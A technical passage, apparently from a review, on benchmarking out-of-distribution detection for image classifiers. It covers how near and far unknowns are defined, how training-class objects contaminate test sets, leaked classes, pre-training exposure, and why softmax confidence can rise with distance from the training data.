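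A classifier's accuracy on the known classes is also a better predictor of its ability to reject unknown ones on the hard set than on the easy set. Across several types of network, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and AUROC of 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Among ResNets alone, the correlation was almost perfect on both.

Adding up an unknown class's distances to all the training classes can obscure the fact that it is close to one of them. Suppose there are four training classes. One unknown class is 2 links from one of them and 12 links from each of the others, for a total of 38. Another is 8 links from each of the four, for a total of 32. The second class counts as nearer, although a classifier would probably mistake the first for a training class more often.

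Path lengths also reflect how people organise concepts, which doesn't always match how things look. WordNet places a dolphin closer to a bat than to a shark because dolphins and bats are both mammals.

### Separating meaning from appearance

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) consider meaning and appearance separately, which gives four kinds of input.

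| | Looks like the training images | Looks different from the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Has the meaning of a training class | In-distribution | Shifted |
| Has a different meaning | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |

For the classifier of dog and cat photographs, a photograph of a fox is near and a pencil sketch of a dog is shifted. A pencil sketch of a fox is far, because both its class and its style differ from the training data. The sketched fox would count as near under WordNet distance, because foxes and dogs are close relatives and the tree contains no information about drawing style.

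Measuring appearance is harder than it sounds. Winkens and colleagues point out that comparing two images pixel by pixel can only identify nearly identical ones. Mukhoti and colleagues instead use a measure called LPIPS, which compares what a trained network computes from the two images at several layers:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\, \lVert f^l(x_1) - f^l(x_2) \rVert^2$$

Here $f^l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are its height and width. A small $d$ means the images look alike.

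For meaning, they train several classifiers on the same classes and measure how much the classifiers disagree about an image. With $T$ classifiers that give class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, and with $H$ standing for entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the disagreement is

$$I(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t)$$

Suppose one of two classifiers is certain that an image shows a cat and the other is certain that it shows a dog. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0. The disagreement is the difference, 0.69. If both classifiers had answered 50–50, the disagreement would be 0 because their predictions would be identical.

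Mukhoti and colleagues use both measures to generate near unknowns. They train a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They also train the first network to keep $d$ small and $I$ large, so that its images resemble the training data but the classifiers disagree about them.

This produces unknowns without an outside dataset, but high disagreement doesn't prove that an image belongs to no training class, because the classifiers could also disagree about a badly drawn cat. Mukhoti and colleagues object that earlier definitions of "near" lack a model-independent measure, yet their method uses one trained network to measure appearance and several more to measure meaning.

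Detectors that had seemed reliable did consistently worse on the generated images. Standard tests had left little room for improvement. One strong network reached an AUROC of about 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and over 99.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. But Mukhoti and colleagues report that the models ranked in the same order on the generated images as on the standard datasets. They conclude that developers might not need a separate OOD dataset.

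That conclusion depends on the stated assumption that the standard datasets indicate real-world performance. If they don't, the two tests could agree and both be wrong. Even if both tests rank the models in the same order, the ranking doesn't show how many unknowns the best model would accept.

### Distance inside a network

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors score an input by how far its features lie from those of the training data. If a researcher defined near unknown classes as those with a small distance under one of these detectors, those classes would be hard for that detector by definition.

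The distance can also miss large differences. Winkens and colleagues illustrate this with points that have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two classes that differ only in $x_1$. A network can classify every training point correctly while discarding $x_2$. An unknown point with an ordinary $x_1$ and a very large $x_2$ then has the same features as a training point, so the distance between them inside the network is zero even though they are far apart in the original data.

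Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a different internal measure, the curvature of the network's loss. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and its curvature is how sharply it bends when the weights change slightly. They averaged two summaries of curvature over the datasets in each OpenOOD group: the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the trace, which is the sum of the curvature over all directions.

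| Trained on | Measure | Known images | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Largest eigenvalue | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest eigenvalue | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| CIFAR-100 | Trace | 10,578 | 25,447 | 26,034 |
| ImageNet-1k | Largest eigenvalue | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |
| ImageNet-1k | Trace | 26,834 | 46,543 | 61,296 |

The values in every row rise from known to near to far, which gives the groups some support because nobody used this measure to create them. However, how much farther away the far group is depends on the summary used, even within one network. On CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalue for the far unknowns is more than three times that for the near ones, but the trace is only 2% higher.

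### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues proposed a measure that uses labelled images of the unknown classes. To compare CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, for example, they combine the two datasets and train five networks to recognise all 110 classes. They then test the networks on new images of the unknown classes and record how much probability the networks mistakenly assign to the original training classes.

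For one image $x$, let $c_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$, averaged over the five networks. The confusion log probability (CLP) of a set of unknown test images $D$ is

$$\mathrm{CLP}(D) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

where $C_{\text{in}}$ is the set of original training classes. Suppose $D$ contains three images, and the networks give the training classes a total probability of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18 on them. The mean is 0.10, so the CLP is $\log 0.10$, or about −2.3. Values closer to zero mean nearer unknowns.

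$D$ can be a whole dataset or a single class. The table shows the lowest and highest values that Winkens and colleagues found among the classes of each unknown dataset. The last column converts these values back to probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Trained on | Unknowns | Their description | CLP | Mean probability of a training class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% |
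| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near and far | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Far | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% |

CIFAR-100 classes vary widely in their distance from CIFAR-10. The farthest is about as far away as the nearest house-number digit, while the networks confuse the nearest with CIFAR-10 almost half the time. Mohseni and OpenOOD call the whole dataset near, which groups very different tests together. The measure is also asymmetric, so swapping the known and unknown datasets changes the result.

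Unlike plain difficulty, CLP doesn't use the score of the detector under test, so it can help explain that detector's results. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Winkens and colleagues list an AUROC of 86.4% for maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-100 and 89.9% on SVHN. For a detector based on Gram matrices, which describe how a network's features vary together, the figures are 79.0% and 99.5%. Both detectors did better on SVHN, the farther dataset, but maximum softmax probability gained 3.5 points and the Gram matrix detector gained 20.5.

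The networks used to compute CLP are trained on labelled examples of the unknown classes, which no detector has. A high CLP therefore identifies classes that are hard to separate even with such examples. CIFAR-100's buses and pickup trucks, for instance, are easy to confuse with CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks. A low CLP is less informative about detection, because a network trained on both oranges and cars can easily tell them apart, but a detector must reject an orange without having trained on any.

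The measure also takes more work than the others because researchers need labels for the unknowns and must train new networks for each pair of datasets.

### Difficulty, and the circularity in OpenOOD

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues defined near datasets as those that differ from the training data only by semantic shift, and far datasets as those that also have obvious covariate shift. Fashion-MNIST was therefore near for a classifier of MNIST digits, because its pictures of clothing are unrelated to digits in meaning but have a similar background style. It was far for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

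In v1.5, Zhang and colleagues dropped this rule for ImageNet. They argue that its 1,000 varied classes make it hard to say which unknowns are close in meaning, so they labelled datasets near if detectors did badly on them and far otherwise. The far group includes iNaturalist in v1.5 but did not in the first version.

Zhang and colleagues then observe that detectors often have a much lower AUROC on the near group, and conclude that the two groups differ in difficulty. This is circular, because they used difficulty to create the groups. The gap in the ImageNet suites is therefore not evidence that similarity makes unknowns harder to reject.

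The CIFAR suites avoid this problem because their groups depend on image content, so a difference in AUROC between the groups is a real finding. The ImageNet results can still show, more narrowly, whether datasets that were hard for the original detectors remain hard for newer ones. The grouping is still in use, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the ImageNet split depends on detection difficulty.

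The order doesn't hold for every classifier. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests of EVA02-L, the best detector accepted more of Textures, a far set, than of NINCO, a near one. The cleaned sample of Textures was easier than NINCO, so contamination explains at least part of this reversal.

### Grading difficulty for each model

Galil and colleagues also use difficulty, but they measure it explicitly and separately for each classifier and detector. Their method sorts unknown classes into eleven severity levels, from 0 (easiest) to 10 (hardest). For a classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, the method works as follows.

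1. Start with the classes of ImageNet-21k and remove the ImageNet-1k classes. Then remove broader and narrower versions of them, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is a training class. Also remove duplicates and classes that usually appear in the same picture as a training class, such as pool tables, which appear with pool balls.
2. Drop every class with fewer than 200 images. For each of the others, pick 200 at random and divide them into 150 for measuring difficulty and 50 for testing.
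3. Run the classifier and detector on the 150 images and average their scores. For an unknown class $y$ with measurement images $E_y$, the severity score is

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{x \in E_y} S(x)$$

4. Sort the classes from the lowest severity score to the highest. A high score means that the classifier is confident about images it should reject.
5. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, one class at a time, so that each position gives a group of classes with similar scores.
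6. Choose eleven of these groups, at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile of the window positions.
7. Test the classifier on the 50 reserved images from each class in the chosen groups, with the ImageNet validation images as the known inputs.

If 15,000 classes remain after filtering, the window has 14,001 possible positions. Level 0 contains the 1,000 classes with the lowest scores, level 5 contains classes 7,001 to 8,000, and level 10 contains the last 1,000. Each level has 50,000 test images. The window is necessary because there are too many possible groups to consider them all. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{1722}$ ways to choose 1,000 classes from 20,000 unknown ones.

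Some classes will have a high average partly because their 150 measurement images happened to be confusing. If the test reused those images, the hardest level would look harder than it is. Keeping the measurement and test images separate prevents this error.

Galil and colleagues applied the method to 525 ImageNet classifiers, using maximum softmax probability as the score. Performance fell for all of them as severity rose, and was close to chance at level 10. The sorting should produce this fall, so it isn't a new finding about nearness. A developer can choose the level that suits the application, such as a middle level for an entertainment app or the hardest one for a medical system.

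The viceroy butterfly is an example from the highest level. It isn't an ImageNet-1k class, but the monarch butterfly is, and the two have nearly the same orange and black pattern. An expert can recognise the viceroy by a black line across its hindwing. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

Whether a classifier should reject a viceroy depends on what its users need. A butterfly survey would need to tell the species apart, while a photo album might not. Galil and colleagues keep such lookalikes by default, but their code lets users remove them. The code has a similar option for manufactured objects, such as cue balls and ping-pong balls.

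### The same class can be easy for one model and hard for another

The viceroy is unusual in being hard for every model. Galil and colleagues found that most unknown classes appear at each severity level, from 0 to 10, for at least one of the 525 models. They conclude that hardness is usually subjective and varies greatly between models.

"At least one" is a weak condition with so many models. A class could be at level 9 for 500 of them and still meet it if the other 25 were spread over the remaining levels. The finding shows that almost no class has a fixed difficulty, but not how much two typical models disagree. The paper also reports that the ranking of models stays similar across most levels, so they can disagree about which classes are hard and still keep roughly the same order.

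Which unknown classes are near depends partly on how the model was trained. The best version of CLIP, a vision-language model, had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other models, but at level 10 it fell below the median. Galil and colleagues suggest that CLIP may confuse a butterfly with a monarch butterfly because both names contain "butterfly", even when they look different. An ordinary classifier doesn't use class names, so only visual similarity would mislead it.

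This model-dependence is a problem for any fixed test set selected using one model. ImageNet-O is the clearest example, because its makers kept images that ResNet-50 misclassified with high confidence. When Galil and colleagues tested all 525 models on it, every other model did better than ResNet-50, and many did quite well. ResNet-50's low score on ImageNet-O is therefore partly a result of how the images were chosen, and another model's higher score doesn't show that it is better at rejecting unknowns in general.

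Giving each model its own test removes this bias, but then two models face different unknown classes, which makes their scores harder to compare. Galil and colleagues argue that the scores are still comparable at level 10. Suppose model A has a higher AUROC on its own hardest classes than model B has on its own. A should do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, so it must beat B on them. A similar argument works for level 0, but not for the levels in between.

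The argument assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which isn't always true. Suppose every known image scores 0.90. If every image of one unknown class scores 0.85, the AUROC is 100% because every known image scores higher. If half the images of another unknown class score 1.00 and half score 0.50, the average is only 0.75, but the AUROC is 50%. The method would rate the first class as more severe, although a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 would reject every image in it and accept every known image.

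## Are the test inputs really unknown to the classifier?

A test input labelled unknown may be hard to reject because it resembles a training class or actually belongs to one. Test images sometimes contain objects from the training classes, and researchers sometimes label a class as unknown even though the classifier was trained on it. Pre-trained models raise a different question, since they may have learned about a class that isn't on their label list.

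### Training-class objects in the test images

ImageNet-1k is especially prone to this contamination because its 1,000 classes cover so many of the things people photograph. To measure how common the problem was, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) drew 400 random images from each of the popular test sets for ImageNet-1k classifiers and looked for objects from the training classes. An image counted as OOD only if it contained no such object, even in the background. They ignored unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

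| Test set | Source of its images | Images with a training-class object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21k | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21k | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21k | 38.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | ImageNet-21k | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | An earlier ImageNet release | 26.9% |
| Textures | Photographs of 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21k | 20.2% |
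| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points, so the large differences between the test sets are real.

Sometimes a whole test class overlaps with a training class. Places includes hayfields, although hay is a training class, and the largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with the training class "mushroom". In other cases the main subject is unknown to the classifier, but a known object appears with it. A photograph labelled "table knife" may also show a plate, and many of the "striped" texture images show zebras.

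Filtering by class name can't solve this. Galil and colleagues built the COOD set with an unusually careful filter, which even caught "hen", a class that has different identification numbers in ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k. Bitterwolf and colleagues still found training-class objects in 38.2% of the images. This is partly because WordNet's hierarchy doesn't always match what the photographs show. WordNet doesn't place "police dog" above or below any other dog class, so a filter based on the hierarchy keeps it. But most of the "police dog" photographs show German shepherds, which are a training class. Filtering by name also can't detect a training-class object that appears beside the labeled one, such as a plate next to a knife.

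In *COSTARR*, a paper that proposes a new detector, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) warn that the open-set splits of ImageNet-21K-P, which are the easy and hard halves of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, overlap with ImageNet-1k by more than 40%. Their warning cites the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. They also give an overlap of 20% for OpenImage-O, although the audit found 4.9% and they elsewhere describe the set as having no significant overlap.

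### What contamination does to a score

Let $c$ be the share of test images that contain a training-class object, $t$ the share of real unknowns that the detector accepts, and $a$ the share of contaminated images that it accepts. The measured FPR@95 is then

$$\text{observed FPR} = (1-c)\,t + c\,a$$

If the contaminated images score like ordinary known images, $a$ is 0.95, because the threshold accepts 95% of known images. With 20% contamination, a true rate of 20% would be measured as $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.35$. Even a perfect detector would appear to accept 19% of the unknowns.

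Contamination has a similar effect on AUROC. A contaminated image that scores like a known one counts as correctly ranked in half of its comparisons with known images, so the same 20% contamination lowers a true AUROC of 95% to $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 50 = 86\%$.

The assumed value of 0.95 is often too high. Many of the known objects are partly hidden or in the background, and a classifier may not recognise them. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for the EVA02-L classifier allow a rough check. On Places, the classifier accepted 25.3% of the full set and 9.2% of the cleaned sample. With 59.5% contamination, this implies that it accepted about 36% of the contaminated images. The same calculation for all 11 sets with a cleaned sample gives values between 22% and 75%. These estimates are imprecise because the samples are small and the best detector may differ between the full and cleaned versions.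 Still, they suggest that 0.95 is closer to a worst case than to a typical value.

### Why a better detector can lose more

Subtracting the true rate from the observed one shows how much contamination adds to the score:

$$\text{observed FPR} - t = c\,(a - t)$$

This penalty grows as the detector gets better at rejecting real unknowns, which lowers $t$, and as the classifier gets better at recognising known objects, which raises $a$.

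The penalty can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose half the test images are contaminated. A strong system accepts 10% of real unknowns and 90% of contaminated images, so its observed acceptance rate is 50%. A weaker system accepts 20% of real unknowns and 60% of contaminated images, so its observed rate is 40%. The weaker system appears better although it accepts twice as many real unknowns.

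Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a test photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. "Orange" is a training class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 labelled the image "squirrel monkey", but with low enough confidence that the detector rejected it, which counted as a success.

Whether a system should accept that photograph is debatable, since a user who asked about the bat would not want "orange" as the answer. Either way, the image is a poor test case because a system can get credit for failing to recognise something.

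They also measured the effect on two detectors that used the same vision transformer. Removing the contaminated images from a sample of Species lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore hidden part of the Mahalanobis detector's advantage. With one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed errors on Species were images containing a training-class object.

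Rabinowitz and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their detector with an older one called PostMax. They looked at every Places image that their detector accepted and PostMax rejected, and concluded that all of them visibly overlapped with ImageNet training images, as did nearly all of the corresponding SUN images. They published the images, but the finding would be stronger if other people had checked them, because the researchers were judging their own method's apparent mistakes.

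### Why near unknowns are especially exposed

Near test sets use classes close to the training classes, where it is hardest to say what counts as new. For example, one ImageNet-1k label includes both the word "orangutan" and the scientific name of the Bornean orangutan. The Sumatran orangutan is a different species, but it also fits the word "orangutan", so a classifier that accepts it has not made a clear mistake.

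Selecting unknowns for their difficulty makes this worse. Suppose 5% of a large pool of images are contaminated, and a classifier accepts 95% of these but only 10% of the real unknowns. If researchers keep only the images that the classifier accepts, a third of the resulting test set is contaminated. The classifier was correct to accept those images, but the researchers would count them as errors.

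Choosing distant classes doesn't keep known objects out of the background. SSB-easy is more contaminated than SSB-hard, and Places has the highest contamination rate because ordinary scenes contain many common objects.

### How NINCO avoids contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set for ImageNet-1k requires checking the images by hand. An automatic filter would need a detector that could already solve the problems the test is supposed to pose. They therefore checked every image in their own set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects").

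The candidate classes came mostly from Species, with others from food photographs, nursing-home objects and new web searches. Each was checked against WordNet definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and kept only if it fitted none of the words in any ImageNet-1k label. Sumatran orangutans would fail this test because "orangutan" is a label. Northern elephant seals pass because they have no external ears, unlike the sea lions that form a training class.

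They then looked at each image and removed it if a training-class object was even partly visible, or if they couldn't tell. They also removed images that did not show the unknown object itself, such as photographs of animal tracks. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, the screen showed a vision transformer's five most likely labels for each image. The remaining images cover 64 classes.

The displayed labels may introduce a small bias, because a checker is more likely to overlook an object that the transformer also missed. Even careful checkers make mistakes, as the second round of annotation for Fi-ImageNet-1k showed. But the standard was much stricter than for the older sets. The same team also released 2,715 cleaned images from its samples of eleven of the older sets.

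Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's 64 classes to be varied and difficult rather than sampling possible unknowns at random, so even a clean score on NINCO depends on their choice.

### A training class relabelled as unknown

A test can fail even if every image is correctly labelled. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors measure an input's distance from a collection of known examples, called the fit set. To use one of the classifier's own classes as an unknown, researchers must remove it from the fit set and retrain the network without it. Skipping the retraining saves a lot of work, but then the network has already learned the "unknown" class.

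*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a test on the Tobacco document collection that mistakenly used memos as the unknown class. The network had trained on memos, and they were still in the fit set. The detector switched off parts of this transformer network in 25 patterns, recorded how its internal representation changed, and calculated a Mahalanobis distance from those changes. Its AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance.

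Balachandran then retrained the network without memos, using five random seeds. The last column of the table shows results for a simple linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, learned from labelled examples of both groups.

| Memos | Original detector | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data and fit set | 32.6% | 55.5% | 63.4% | 100.0% |
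| Removed from both | 91.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 98.5% |

An AUROC near 50% is unsurprising when the detector treats a class like any other known class. The score can fall lower if the class lies closer to the centre of the fit set than most known inputs do, as apparently happened with memos. The original network, which had never trained on advertisements, gave 93.6% when they were the unknown class. Retraining without résumés, forms or scientific documents gave between 81.8% and 89.1%.

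### A test for this leak, and its limits

Balachandran proposes a way to find the mistake without retraining. It flags a class if the classifier with labels reaches an AUROC of at least 95% while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors stays below 65%. The reasoning is that a network learns to separate its own training classes, whereas a new class that is hard for detectors is usually harder to separate, even with labels. For example, when a newsgroup about Mac hardware was the unknown class in a text test, the detectors scored between 51% and 60%, but the classifier with labels reached only 88.2%, so the class would not be flagged.

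To check the rule, he ran 52 tests with four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm among 32 clean tests. Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", which lies towards the edge of the known data, so the detectors partly rejected it even though it was in the fit set. The false alarm came from a hard test with no leak, in which a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was the unknown dataset.

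The counts overstate how strongly these results support the rule, because the 52 tests share only four networks and so aren't independent. The rule is also unreliable on the case that inspired it. When Balachandran applied it to the network's ordinary features, it flagged the memos with only two of the five seeds. It worked consistently only on the original detector's measurements.

A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the fit set, without retraining, and see whether the score jumps. In the controlled tests, the better detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% with the class in the fit set and between 81% and 100% without it. The higher score can be evidence of a leak, but it doesn't measure how well the system rejects a new class, because the network was still trained on the removed class.

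Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of datasets, and it flagged only the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair that had already caused the false alarm. He concludes that taking the unknowns from a second dataset does not introduce this leak, which makes sense because none of those images enter the fit set. He didn't test the large ImageNet suites.

### When an unseen class overlaps with the known ones

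Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) also use the word "leakage" in *Testing the Test*, but for a different problem. They study tests that withhold one class from a dataset and fit an anomaly detector on the rest. The withheld class is absent from the fit set, but its images may lie among those of the known classes.

To measure this, they take each image $i$ and find its $k$ nearest neighbours in some representation, such as raw pixels. If $y_i$ is the image's class and $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is its set of neighbours, the leakage is the share of neighbours from other classes:

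$$\ell_k(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbb{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

If seven of an image's ten neighbours come from other classes, its leakage is 0.7. A dataset's index is the average leakage of its images. With ten equally common classes and neighbours chosen at random, the index would be about 0.9.

The index, measured on pixels, was 0.24 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 0.76 for CIFAR-10. Ascárate and colleagues withheld each class in turn and ran three detectors. The AUROC fell below 50% in 3% of the Fashion-MNIST tests and 43% of the CIFAR-10 tests. Reversing the score would improve some CIFAR-10 results but worsen others, because the better direction for the score depends on which class is unknown.

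Their experiments used pixels and the features of a network trained without labels. A classifier separates its training classes much more cleanly, so the index should be lower on a classifier's features. When Balachandran computed the index on his 52 tests, it averaged 0.087 for the leaked ones and 0.094 for the clean ones, and distinguished the two groups no better than chance. A leaked class can form a tidy cluster of its own and still be in the fit set. The comparison favours Balachandran's method, since he designed those tests to contain the mistake his method is meant to detect. But the results show that a low index can't rule out a leak of this kind.

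### Classes seen in pre-training

Developers now build many classifiers by taking a network pre-trained on a very large collection of images and fine-tuning it on their own list of classes. A class can therefore be missing from that list even though the network processed thousands of examples of it during pre-training.

Tests normally treat an input as unknown if its class is not on the classifier's label list. In an early example, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unknown dataset. CIFAR-10's dogs and ships are common in large image collections, so the model may have seen similar images in pre-training. *What Remains OOD?* (2026), which presents a benchmark for vision-language models, reports that the common approach is still to fix the known and unknown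 data before the evaluation.

Whether a network pre-trained on ImageNet-1k has "seen" CIFAR-10 depends on whether we mean the images' appearance or their classes. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treats the CIFAR images as unfamiliar to such a network because their low resolution makes them look so different, but many of them belong to classes the network has been trained on.

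Miyai and colleagues compared these images with unknowns that resemble the pre-training data in both class and appearance. These familiar unknowns were images held back from pre-training, drawn from 30 ImageNet-1k classes. The team trained only the last layer of each network on CIFAR-10 and used maximum softmax probability as the score. Some networks had been pre-trained with class labels, and others with self-supervised methods such as MoCo v2 and DINO, which learn from images alone.

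| Network | Pre-training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as unknown | AUROC, familiar ImageNet classes as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 90.7% | 88.3% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| ViT-S | With labels | 92.5% | 90.7% | 98.2% |
| ViT-S | DINO | 92.3% | 86.1% | 80.0% |

Networks pre-trained with labels did better on the familiar classes than on CIFAR-100, while self-supervised networks did worse on the familiar classes. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the features are arranged. Pre-training with labels gathers each class's features into a tight cluster, which tends to stay outside the regions that the new classifier assigns to its own classes. Self-supervised features are more scattered, so some fall inside those regions. Miyai and colleagues report a similar weakness in CLIP.

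The table shows that familiar unknowns aren't always easier to reject. But it doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, because the two unknown datasets also differ in resolution and content.

### Does exposure invalidate the test?

In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues argue that CLIP has probably learned about many test classes from its web data, and that this can inflate results. They are particularly concerned about detectors that use names or phrases for things outside the label list, which may recognise a familiar object instead of inferring that it is new. They also point out that this exposure can hurt detection if it leads the model to put an unknown into a known class. They give reasons for these claims but no measurements.

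The opposing view is that rejection only requires a system to recognize the classes on its list. In the 2021 study, one author sorted CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images by hand and reached an AUROC of about 96%. That person had obviously seen cars and dogs before, but nobody would call the result invalid for that reason. Miyai and colleagues argue that familiar unknowns are realistic because users of a web application will often submit the kinds of images found in pre-training data.

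Pre-training on ImageNet-21k generally improved results on NINCO, so Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether the gain was larger for unknown classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k. They found no substantial difference, which suggests that the benefit came from better features in general rather than from exposure to the overlapping classes. With only 64 classes, however, they could have missed a modest effect.

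Pre-training on a class can do little to help a classifier reject it later. ImageNet-21k has a "fur seal" class, and a vision transformer trained on all of that dataset's classes labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seal photographs correctly. But a transformer pre-trained on the same dataset and then trained on the ImageNet-1k classes accepted 98% of the photographs when paired with a Mahalanobis detector. It often misclassified them as sea lions.

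Another approach is to limit exposure from the start. Two of the networks that Rabinowitz and colleagues tested in 2025 were pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k. With their detector, one of these, Hiera-H, reached an AUROC of 90.7% on NINCO and 97.3% on iNaturalist plants, so high scores are possible without a larger pre-training dataset. The experiment doesn't show how much exposure would raise the scores. Measuring that would require two networks that differ only in whether their pre-training included the unknown classes.

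Li and colleagues recommend replacing everyday objects with images from specialised fields, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs. This should reduce exposure during training, although a web-scale dataset may include some of those images too. A classifier of household objects can easily reject a pathology slide, so the known classes would have to come from the same field to keep the test difficult.

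Whether exposure to the test classes during pre-training matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. A photo app will mostly receive pictures of things that are common on the web, so it is fair to test it on unknown classes that appeared in its pre-training data. A system meant to flag newly discovered species will encounter classes that no pre-training dataset could have included. Testing it on familiar classes doesn't measure that ability, so its developers would do better to choose species first photographed after the pre-training data were collected.

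## Does rejecting near unknowns predict rejecting distant ones?

Developers often test on near unknowns because these tend to be harder to reject, and assume that a system that rejects them will also reject anything more distant. For example, if a classifier of dogs and cats can reject a fox, it should also reject a bridge or static from a broken camera. If so, one difficult proxy test set could replace every easier one.

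The assumption that rejecting near unknowns predicts rejecting distant ones combines three claims, each supporting a different decision. If distant unknowns are easier to reject on average, a developer whose detector accepts 20% of near unknowns can expect it to accept fewer than 20% of distant ones. If classifiers rank in the same order on near and distant unknowns, the developer can use the near test to choose between two networks. If detectors also keep their order, the developer can use the same test to choose between a softmax score and a Mahalanobis score for the chosen network.

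One of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose system A has an AUROC of 85% on near unknowns and 90% on distant ones, and system B has 80% and 99%. Distant unknowns are easier for both systems, but if we chose between them by their AUROC on near unknowns, we would choose A, which is worse at rejecting distant ones.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

Consider a classifier whose input is a single number $x$. The training examples of one class lie between −1.5 and −0.5, and those of the other lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The classifier gives the right-hand class the probability

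$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

and the left-hand class gets the rest. The maximum softmax probability therefore depends only on how far $x$ is from 0, the boundary between the classes. If the training points are evenly spread, a threshold of 0.75 accepts 95% of them.

| Input $x$ | Distance to the nearest training point | Maximum softmax probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | Reject |
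| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.599 | Reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0.881 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.982 | Accept |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.99995 | Accept |

The classifier is least confident halfway between the classes and most confident far outside the training data. The inputs at 0 and 2 are equally far from the nearest training point, but the classifier rejects only the one at 0. A proxy test set of unknowns at 0 would give an AUROC of 100%, and one of unknowns at 5 would give 0%.

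Switching to the maximum logit doesn't help. The logits $x$ and $-x$ produce these probabilities, and the larger logit is 0 for the input at 0 and 5 for the input at 5. The energy score also rises.

A detector that used the distance to the nearest training point would reject the input at 5 before the one at 0. By definition, if that detector rejects near unknowns, it also rejects more distant ones. But the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors measure distance in a network's feature space, where a large difference between inputs can disappear, as in Winkens and colleagues' example.

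Tajwar and colleagues used the same mechanism in the artificial example where softmax had an AUROC of 0%. Its two classes are clusters centred on (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the unknowns are centred on (6.5, 6.5). The unknowns and the second cluster are on the same side of the boundary, but the unknowns are about three times as far from it, so a linear classifier is more confident about them than about the known points.

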